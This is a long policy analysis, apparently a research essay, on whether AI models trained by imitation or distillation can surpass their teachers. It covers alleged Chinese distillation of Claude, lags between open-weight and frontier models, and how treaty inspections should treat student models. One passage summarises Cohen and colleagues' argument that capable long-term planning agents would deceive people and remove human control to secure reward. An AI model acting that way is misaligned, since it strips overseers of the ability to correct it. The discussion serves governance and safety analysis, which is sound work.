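Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that reading is no substitute for changing a model's weights. A developer trains a language model on data with all of linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. The developer then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context, the text it can use while it works. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't directly answer, and develop the subject further.

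Byrnes predicts that a language model could not learn linear algebra from textbooks while its weights stay fixed. The subject consists of ideas that depend on one another, such as matrices, determinants and eigenvectors, and a typical textbook sentence relates one unfamiliar idea to another. The model has to make sense of that sentence in a single forward pass, which is one trip through the network's fixed stack of layers to produce one token. It then begins the next token with the same weights, so the books are as unfamiliar as before. A person would also be lost at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and she would start to understand the sentences.

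Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes offers indirect support for his view. For example, he points out that companies spend billions of dollars on training data, and he cites reports that models fall back on familiar ideas when the work is very new. Both observations also fit the weaker view that models learn less efficiently from context than from training.

### Replies and answers

One reply is that a model can take notes. An agent that finds the cause of a bug can write down where to look next time, and it will have the note when a similar bug comes up. Byrnes answers that notes are only more material to study, like a textbook. If a student of linear algebra could send her notebook back to herself before she began, she would still need weeks to learn the subject. He thinks a model would do no better with the notes of the mathematicians who invented linear algebra.

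A more technical reply is that reasoning across many tokens removes the limit on depth. Within one forward pass, each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, so a model with 100 layers can take at most about 100 steps that depend on one another. But each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer, so over 1,000 tokens it could in principle take 100,000 dependent steps. It might work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text, and then use that explanation to develop the next idea.

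Byrnes answers that the explanation still has to pass through the same layers each time. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered matrices. His critics think a good enough explanation might exist, and neither side has shown whether one does. But the critics expect a model to learn to write such explanations mainly through reinforcement learning, so Byrnes could still be right about imitation even if they are right about language models.

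Others say that Byrnes has found a limit of transformers, not of imitation. A network that carries a large internal state from one step to the next could in principle store what it learns in that state. One critic reported training a small network of this kind to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several gambling machines pays best. The training examples lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning until step 100. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle but doubts that it would work for anything as complicated as human learning, and the gambling task is much simpler than that.

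Several research teams have trained transformers on the full learning histories of reinforcement learning agents and reported that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes thinks these studies confuse learning a solution with learning a better way to find solutions. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a game can then beat it in five minutes by using the friend's solution. He proposes a cleaner test: end the recorded history well before the agent stops improving, and see whether the transformer continues past that point. This would directly test whether imitating a learner can produce learning beyond what was recorded, and it would need only one game.

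The most practically important reply is periodic retraining. A model could work on a problem for weeks using its context, then the developer would fine-tune it on its best output and start again. Some researchers are also training networks that turn a document into a small update to a model's weights almost instantly. Byrnes says the continual learning in such a system comes from the code that collects data and updates the weights, not from imitation. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights this way.

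His first point is fair as a description, but it doesn't help someone writing a rule. Each round of retraining would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which a rule permitting imitation would presumably allow. The results with terminal agents suggest that such rounds bring real gains at first, but that the gains then level off, at least when the tasks stay the same. No one knows whether the gains could continue for as long as a human career.

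Some critics also question how much new learning advancing the frontier requires. A person who spends a day exploring unfamiliar software learns a lot. Byrnes replies that someone who had already read billions of lines of code could do the same work by recombining what they knew. But if he is right, a great deal of valuable work needs no new concepts, possibly including much of the research that improves AI. An imitator could then advance the frontier for some time before reaching the limit he describes.

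### Whether recent mathematics settles it

In late 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Copying the best mathematicians' proofs could not have been enough, because no mathematician had solved these problems. If the systems had learned only by imitation, their success would be strong evidence against the frontier limit.

But leading developers also train their models by reinforcement learning, and mathematics suits it unusually well because proof-checking software can identify which attempts succeeded. Byrnes had made a similar point about an earlier system that relied on a proof checker, noting that people did mathematics for centuries without one. The results therefore reflect both methods and are weak evidence about imitation alone. To test imitation alone, a developer would have to give the same problems to a model trained only on human work, without reinforcement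 learning or the output of models that had been through it.

The results are slightly more relevant to Byrnes's wider doubts about language models. He cited mathematicians who thought these models had produced no useful new concepts, and solving an old problem doesn't necessarily require a new concept. A model that invented a new theory and then built on it at length with its weights unchanged would be better evidence against him.

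## Chinese laboratories and the gap to the best models

Most of the students described so far learned from a teacher well short of the best system available, so they could beat it without showing much about whether imitation can take a developer past the best existing system. The AI industry offers a more direct test, because American companies accuse several Chinese companies of training on the output of the best models on sale. If imitation can't take a developer past those models, the accused companies should stay behind the ones they copy.

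Chinese laboratories have so far trailed the best models by roughly three to seven months. It is harder to say why, because these companies also run their own reinforcement learning and have far less computing power.

### What the American companies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

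| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, rewording answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, using and coordinating tools |

About 99% of the exchanges came from Moonshot and MiniMax, which mainly wanted agentic skills. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within a day.

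In this dispute, "distillation" covers more than copying a teacher's behaviour. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards, and Anthropic says that laboratories also use Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, while the stronger model grades them or writes the tasks.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed reported the accusation. Jon Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September, China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

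That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, ran the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the total Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's written reasoning to fine-tune three generations of Qwen and had Claude help build environments for reinforcement learning.

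Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in a joint advisory from September 2026. They named six companies and described copying as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

There is little reason to doubt that large-scale copying took place. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its records, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. The agencies' account of what the copying achieved is less reliable. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both models came out months after the original R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

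### How much the copying contributed

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would total 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert's institute used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its open Olmo 3 model, and he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. The copied data was therefore enough to improve a model noticeably.

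On the same assumption, MiniMax collected 130 to 325 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 to 85 billion, and DeepSeek 1.5 to 4 billion. Lambert expected DeepSeek's tokens to have a negligible effect on its next model.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, treats the volume of copied data as more important. It says that even if the three companies had divided the total, each one's share would be orders of magnitude larger than the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much data as R1's fine-tuning used, which is closer to one order of magnitude, and DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than its R1 data.

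CNAS has a better argument, based on the companies' behaviour. The companies are skilled and compete fiercely, so they probably wouldn't put this much effort into data that didn't help. CNAS adds that China has relatively few firms selling expert-written data and reinforcement learning environments, so its developers may depend on American models instead. These are good reasons to think that copying helps, but they don't show how much it helps.

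Lambert doubts that copying is a crucial factor. He points out that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. With the terminal agents, for example, Claude was the best agent of the four teachers but produced the worst students.

He also argues that copying matters less now that the best models need large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the computing power goes to generating the student's own attempts, which another company's model can't do for it. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also acknowledges that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, but still recommends that the American government consider sanctions.

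CNAS describes two ways copying could help. A strong model can grade work that is hard to check automatically, such as converting a large program into another programming language. Fine-tuning a student model on the strong model's solutions also gives it more early successes in reinforcement learning, the kind of start that Verma's search agent and OpenAI's Minecraft agent needed. Copying can therefore spare a developer the least productive part of reinforcement learning, but the developer still has to run the rest.

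In her April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence of copying and that it clearly helped Chinese developers, but that it was "far from the only factor" and probably not even the main one. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Chinese researchers are themselves inventive, and American companies also lose know-how through hacking and when employees change jobs. In her account, copying lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but can't reproduce a whole model.

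Anthropic has since reported that distillation brought "significant uplift" in agentic tasks, coding and reasoning in its own research, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. This is more direct evidence than the size of the campaigns. But a company with a strong training programme might have achieved some of the same improvement without copying.

Properly measuring how much the copied data contributes would require training the same model twice, with and without that data. CNAS notes that outside analysts have neither the companies' base models nor their data, and that a full-scale experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are a poor substitute. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Coding skill may be easier to copy, or companies with limited resources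 may concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

Toner's judgement fits this evidence best. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that copying is the core of the companies' strategy, but scale and sophistication are better measures of effort than of results.

### How far behind the copiers are

The available measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is close to comparing copiers with the companies they copy, because the leading open-weight models come from companies on the agencies' list.

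In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compares an open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a broad index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

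The exact lag depends on the measurement date. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, 52 days after Fable 5.1 appeared.

The type of test matters more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives average lags on another broad index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that agents can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Epoch AI's Alexander Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

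| Skill | Who measured it | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Long agentic tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general lag has stayed at three to four months for about a year. The lag in cybersecurity is longer, though AISI found that it had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025. A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the model in Barry's comparison, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

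The shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. Lambert also thinks Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look slightly closer to the best models than they are.

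Companies may also have better unreleased models. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to copy Claude Mythos 5, which is not available to the general public. Since the frontier limit concerns the best system in existence, the relevant gap may be longer than comparisons of public models show.

In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the main index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Simon Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

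Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore have surpassed one of Moonshot's teacher models. According to the agencies, the previous Kimi model learned from Fable 5. No public closed model before Fable 5.1 had reached 337 on Raschka's index, so Fable 5 must have scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot may also have used newer teachers, and its own reinforcement learning could explain the difference. Either way, the result is consistent with the frontier limit, because Opus 5.5 was still ahead.

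### Why a steady gap proves little

The frontier limit predicts that copiers will stay behind, but so does the time it takes to copy. Suppose the best public model improves by $r$ points a month. A copier collects that model's answers, then takes $T$ months to train and release a student that scores $g$ points higher than its teacher. On release day, the student's lag in months is

$$\text{lag} = T - \frac{g}{r}$$

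Epoch AI found that an average lag of four months in 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its index, which implies that $r$ is about 2 points per month. If copying takes four months, a four-month lag means students match their teachers. If copying takes six months, the same lag means students beat their teachers by 4 points, but they would need to beat them by 12 to match the newest model. Students could therefore beat their teachers every time and still never take the lead.

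A shortage of computing power would also keep Chinese laboratories behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold difference equals about two years of growth. This comparison is rough, because national totals include chips that serve customers and leave out chips that Chinese companies use abroad. But the observed lag is so much shorter than two years that something is probably helping Chinese developers keep up. It could be copying, published research, more efficient methods or all three.

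How much a laboratory gains from copying also depends on its computing power. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, explains that a student model's ability depends partly on how many of the teacher's answers its developer can obtain and partly on the computing power available to train it. A developer with more chips might get closer to the teacher using the same data.

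A lag of a few months may also be normal for any developer that isn't in the lead. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, before the campaigns that the agencies describe. Amazon owns some of the world's largest data centres, yet its Ergo model, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026.

There is also no clear group of developers who don't copy. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes distillation as standard practice in the industry. He quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

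According to the same article, the investor Kevin Xu suggests that copying may hold companies back because it keeps them from learning the techniques they would need to take the lead. If Xu is right, the gap results from these companies' choice to copy rather than from a limit on what imitation can do. Cutting off their access would then widen the gap at first but might make them stronger competitors later.

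The gap could also grow for reasons unrelated to any limit on imitation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. An imitator with fewer users would have less of this feedback, however well it copied their models.

### What would count against the limit

A Chinese open-weight model taking first place in the rankings would not by itself refute the frontier limit, because the model's own reinforcement learning might have put it there. Mozilla's figures suggest that such a model could take the lead. The length of task that open-weight models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, which can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in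 about 11 months, though one unusually good closed model could change that forecast.

Lambert gives an example of a student that may have surpassed its teacher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. This would violate the frontier limit if Opus had been the best model in existence and imitation had produced the improvement. But the teacher could have been an unreleased version of Opus that was better than both released models, and Anthropic may also have used reinforcement learning on Sonnet.

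For a counterexample to be convincing, a developer would have to document that it trained a model's agentic skills by imitation alone, and disclose any outcome filtering, which some researchers count as reinforcement learning. The model would also have to outperform every other system on long, private tests. That includes unreleased systems, which only the companies that have them could test.

A long pause by the leading developers would also test the frontier limit. While the best models keep improving, copiers are always working from a teacher that is already out of date. If the leaders stopped, the copiers would have time to catch up, and $T$ would no longer matter. Under the frontier limit, developers who used only imitation would approach the leaders' level and stop there. If they improved past it, the limit would be false.

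## Which developers an inspection regime should watch

Stopping the leading developers, even for a while, would take an agreement and inspectors to check compliance. Two published proposals differ on what the inspectors should look for. One would ban a kind of agent, and the other would limit the scale of training and certain research. Neither distinguishes developers who create agentic skill from those who copy it, so readers have to infer most of what the proposals mean for imitation.

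### A ban on long-term planners

Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Science* in April 2024 that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They argue that if an advanced reinforcement learning agent aims to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people's control over it. They also argue that long-term planners have an incentive to deceive people and resist control whether or not they learned by reinforcement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that the length of the plans matters because a plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time to carry out.

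Under this wording, the ban depends on what an agent does, not on how it learned to do it, so a student that learned long-term planning by copying a banned agent would presumably be banned too. A student that copied only people is a harder case, because Cohen and Hutter argued that imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction.

The regulator also has to decide which planners are "sufficiently capable". Cohen and colleagues think that tests of such agents are unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies, so a regulator can't just wait for test results. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, quotes their alternative, which is to treat systems as dangerously capable if developers train them with "enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Osogami notes that they don't say how much is enough, and that the only specific resource they mention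 is the computation used in training. Cohen and colleagues would back the ban with mandatory reporting and controls on production.

Imitation weakens the link between resources and ability that this rule relies on. A student model can gain a lot of ability from a small training run because someone else has already trained the teacher. A regulator could add the teacher's computation to the student's, though this goes beyond the passages Osogami quotes and would require the regulator to know which model the teacher was.

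### A limit on scale and research

The second proposal is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

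| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer declares the code and data; inspectors must approve the run; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The top threshold is already below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what the finished system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They limit computation instead because inspectors can measure it.

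For a run in the monitored range, the developer must submit an estimate of the computation and give a central technical body supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on a list the technical body maintains. The body can also ask for copies of the model during training, order a pause, and test the finished model to see whether the thresholds need to change.

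The draft also requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to one a well-funded university laboratory might have.

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, so limits on scale would weaken if research continued. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It explicitly permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

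The draft would not limit AI to tools. A developer could train a small agent by reinforcement learning without asking permission, as long as the run stayed below 10²² operations and involved no restricted research. The draft would prohibit a run above 10²⁴ operations, even for a model that only answered questions, unless the technical body made an exception. A tools-only rule would forbid the small agent and might allow the large question-answering model. The technical body could bring the draft closer to such a rule by leaving agentic reinforcement learning off its list of approved techniques, but the list applies only to runs above 10²² operations.

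### How small a copying run is

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model, which Osogami also uses, is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on 10,000 trajectories of 20,000 tokens each. The data contains 200 million tokens, so the run takes

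$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{8}) \approx 4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, about 260 times below the draft's lowest threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations. At that speed they would finish this run in about 40 minutes, and a single H100 would finish it in 11 hours.

Training a trillion-parameter model on the same data would still take only about an eighth of the computation allowed without a report. The amount of data matters more, as the table shows for a 32-billion-parameter model. The third and fourth rows use Lambert's estimates, discussed in the previous section.

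| Training run | Tokens | Operations | Compared with the lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 10,000 trajectories | 200 million | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200,000 attempts | 4 billion | 1 × 10²¹ | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on as much data as Olmo 3 | 20 billion | 4 × 10²¹ | 38% |
| Imitation of everything MiniMax may have collected from Claude | 130–325 billion | 2.5–6 × 10²² | 2.5–6 times |

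The reinforcement learning row uses eight operations per parameter per token instead of six because the model also has to generate the attempts. At this size, reinforcement learning would also go unreported. But the largest copying campaigns could produce runs that a developer would have to declare.

A compute threshold sorts training runs by size, not by whether they use reinforcement learning or imitation. It covers the developers who make the strongest teacher models because they also train at very large scale. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, a thousand times the lowest threshold. The threshold does not cover a developer who trains a model to imitate a few thousand of those models' trajectories.

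Lowering the threshold enough to include the example would also cover anyone who uses one H100 overnight. Inspectors would have far more places to visit, and Scher and colleagues already expect locating every cluster of 16 to be hard.

New York's legislature tried to cover student models directly. Its RAISE Act, a safety law for the most powerful AI models, originally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, it also applied to any model distilled from one of these if the computation cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed that clause, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in March 2026, nine months before the law takes effect. The original clause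 could have covered an expensive student but not the one in the example, which needs 11 hours on a chip that cost roughly $31,000 to buy.

### Why watch the developers who make teachers

A regime could accept this limitation and focus on developers whose training creates agentic skill that others could then copy. No one has made the full case for this, but the MIRI draft contains several parts of it.

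Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think locating those with 100,000 chips is easy and locating those with 10,000 is probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect it to become quite difficult. They also estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whereas Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025.

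Having few sites also allows closer inspection. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the draft calls for similarly continuous monitoring of large clusters. Nobody could continuously monitor every laboratory or start-up able to fine-tune a model. The draft also allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but at most 20 a year in each country, which is too few to cover all these developers.

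Timing is another reason. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because afterwards a regime would have to control the use of those systems as well as the training of new ones. The same reasoning seems to apply to teacher models. Before a new skill exists, inspectors need to watch only the developers who might create it. Once a model with that skill is on sale, anyone with access to its output might be able to copy it.

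The last reason is that inspectors who had to check every student model would spend most of their effort on ordinary products, and the burden would fall hardest on the developers least able to bear it. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) is about American restrictions on distillation, not treaty inspections, but some of its points carry over. Distillation is ordinary practice, and it helps smaller developers compete with companies that have far more computing power and user data.

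These are strong practical arguments, but only the timing argument concerns where skill comes from. The others would hold even if the large sites were the wrong ones to watch.

### Skill from other sources

An inspection regime that concentrated on large reinforcement learning programmes would miss new skill that came from elsewhere, possibly from outcome filtering. Osogami describes an agent that continually learns from its own successes. It searches for a good sequence of steps, then fine-tunes its language model to produce the whole sequence directly. It can then skip that search and work on a harder problem. Each round of fine-tuning could be small, although the search might take a lot of computation.

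As the results with terminal agents showed, people disagree about whether a regime should call this imitation or reinforcement learning. For choosing whom to inspect, the label matters less than whether the developer's model ends up with skill that no other available model has, because a model with such skill is a new teacher, whatever method produced it.

The MIRI draft's research rules could apply to a developer even if every training run was tiny. Discovering a much better way to improve agents by filtered imitation would probably count as restricted research, but repeating a known method on new tasks is less likely to. A developer using familiar methods and little computation could therefore make slow progress without breaking the draft's limits on scale or research.

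Developers can also train AI systems to imitate people. A company that records skilled employees at work, or buys such records, can do this without copying another AI system. AlphaStar learned to beat most StarCraft II players by imitating human games, before any reinforcement learning. Where people still outperform every AI system, inspectors who watched only reinforcement learning might overlook a developer whose system is about to match human performance. They would also have to treat large collections of expert trajectories as a possible source of new skill.

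### When spread is the danger

A regime that watches only the developers that produce teacher models does not stop those models' skill from spreading. How much that matters depends on the harm the regime is meant to prevent. If the main danger is losing control of a system far more capable than people, the best system matters most. If the danger is cyberattacks or biological weapons, a model far weaker than the best can be good enough to cause harm, and each additional group that has such a model adds to the risk. Scher and colleagues include both dangers among their reasons for a treaty but design it mainly around loss of control.

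Sokhansanj accepts that the spread of dangerous abilities could justify stronger measures, but argues that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to it. As evidence, Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. This suggests that a capable developer can do well without large-scale copying, but the comparison doesn't show how much copying helped the other two, or how much it would help a group with less expertise.

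Sokhansanj wants the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to investigate distillation. It could study whether distillation meaningfully improves dangerous abilities, and whether a student model inherits its teacher's safeguards. The second question is particularly relevant to inspection. If students tend to copy the skill but not the safeguards, a regime can't treat a student as safe just because inspectors have approved its teacher.

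### Teachers that anyone can download

Many capable teachers are already beyond the reach of inspection. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of them, and the draft treats stopping people from using these as infeasible. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, and the best is now only about three months behind the best public closed model on general tests. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the four teachers of terminal agents, is also free to download.

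A developer that trains a model to imitate a downloaded teacher doesn't need an account with the company that made the teacher. It can generate as many trajectories as its chips allow and can see the probability the teacher gives to every token, which on-policy distillation uses. Inspecting the original company's next training run would not affect any of this.

The draft would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations, which Scher and colleagues describe as a way to prevent large modifications. But that is enough to train a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate about 26 million trajectories of 20,000 tokens each, over a thousand times as many as the terminal-agent researchers used for their final student. The cap would stop a developer from rebuilding such a model on a very large scale, but it would still allow plenty of training in agentic skills.

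The free models already available weaken the case for inspecting developers who train models to imitate closed ones. If a group can get nearly the same skill from a free model, preventing it from copying a commercial one achieves little. Sokhansanj lists this among the questions that need study. The answer probably varies by skill, since free models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than they do in general.

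If imitation can't exceed the best existing system, the models already released limit the skill that copying can spread, and stopping developers from training stronger teacher models would keep that limit from rising. Each stronger open-weight release before an agreement would raise it permanently. If imitation can exceed the best system, other developers could also use the released models as starting points for further progress, so watching only the companies that made them would not be enough.

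### What each claim would mean for inspectors

The teacher limit, the frontier limit and the origin claim each lead to different priorities. The conclusions in the table are inferences from these claims, and none comes from either proposal.

| Claim | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher limit: a student cannot outperform its best teacher | Records of a student's teachers put an upper bound on its skill, so inspectors can use them to decide which students to examine | Records give only a rough guide, and inspectors also have to test the student |
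| Frontier limit: imitation cannot produce a system better than the best existing one | Developers who only imitate matter for spread but not for the frontier | A developer who only imitates may advance the frontier, so inspectors should also watch those with strong teachers and reliable ways to select successes |
| Origin claim: reinforcement learning first created all the skill that imitation passes on | Records lead back to the reinforcement learning that created a skill, and inspectors can concentrate there | Inspectors should also watch developers who learn from people, and records should cover human sources |

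If a regime aims only to stop the best systems from improving, the frontier limit matters most. The origin claim can't replace it, because a developer might use imitation to merge several specialised models into a better one. Inspectors who watched only the developers of the specialised models would miss that advance, even though they had watched every source of the skill.

If the frontier limit is true and the origin claim is false, concentrating on reinforcement learning is safer. Some developers would acquire skills from people without any laboratory's help, but they would not overtake the best existing system. Inspectors would not fully understand how skill spreads, but they would still have a good idea of where the frontier might move.

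A student that slightly beats its teacher is much less of a problem than one that beats it by a wide margin. Inspectors could judge a student by its teacher's ability and allow for a margin, but they would need evidence of how far students can surpass their teachers in the skills that worry them. Chess ratings and scores in a simulated house are a poor substitute for that evidence.

If the main concern is the spread of agentic skill, the regulator needs to know what a particular model can do, whether it is a teacher, a student or both. None of the three claims is enough to decide which developers to inspect.

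Some proposals would regulate finished agents for this reason. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests measuring how much agency a system has and setting a legal maximum, beyond which a developer would have to stop. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Once there is enough evidence that sequences of, say, 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100. A developer would submit the proposed limit, the safety evidence and a list of the agent's available actions. The limit would apply equally to agents trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation.

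Rules like these avoid the question of where a skill came from, but they require regulators to watch everyone who runs an agent, not just those who train one. They also face an objection from Cohen and colleagues that tests of a sufficiently capable planner may not show how it will behave. A test can show that a student has learned to write working cyberattacks, but it is much less able to show that a highly capable planner will always accept human control. Osogami therefore proposes the limit on actions as an addition to compute rules, not a replacement.

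### Records of where training data came from

Most of the priorities in the table depend on knowing who taught a model. The MIRI draft requires developers to disclose all the data for runs above 10²² operations, but a file of commands and results doesn't necessarily identify the person or model that produced it. A record of origin would have to be a separate document, which the draft already lets the technical body request as further documentation.

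The experiments with student models suggest that the record should name the people or models that supplied each set of trajectories, including the version of each model. It should say whether the developer used tests, rewards or another model to select the trajectories, because filtered and unfiltered imitation have different limits. It should also say whether the student acted during training and how many rounds of training it had on its own attempts. An inspector could then tell a single round of copying from a process that might keep improving the student.

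*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) argues that democratic control over the use of data could be an important check on the development of agentic systems. The argument rests on how much data the leading systems need. Imitation gives a different reason to monitor data, because a small set of trajectories can be enough to teach a model the skill. This is also a reason to require records below the compute threshold, where the draft has no requirements. A developer who has just collected 10,000 trajectories can easily record their source, and doing so is far less of a burden than having an inspector on site.

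Records would be most useful if the origin claim or the teacher limit were true, because inspectors could then use them to identify a skill's source or put a bound on its level. Even if both claims are false, records still help inspectors choose which models to test first. Researchers could also use them to compare models with known teachers, which could help answer Sokhansanj's question about how much distillation contributes.

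Inspection compromises privacy, particularly when the teachers are people, because recordings of employees at work can include personal details and trade secrets. The draft's rules for training data offer a template. Under those rules, inspectors have supervised access, the system logs what they look at, and they may not take data off site.

A developer can reliably report the teachers it chose. But developers often start from a model whose own training history is unknown, so no record of everyone and everything a model has learned from will be complete.
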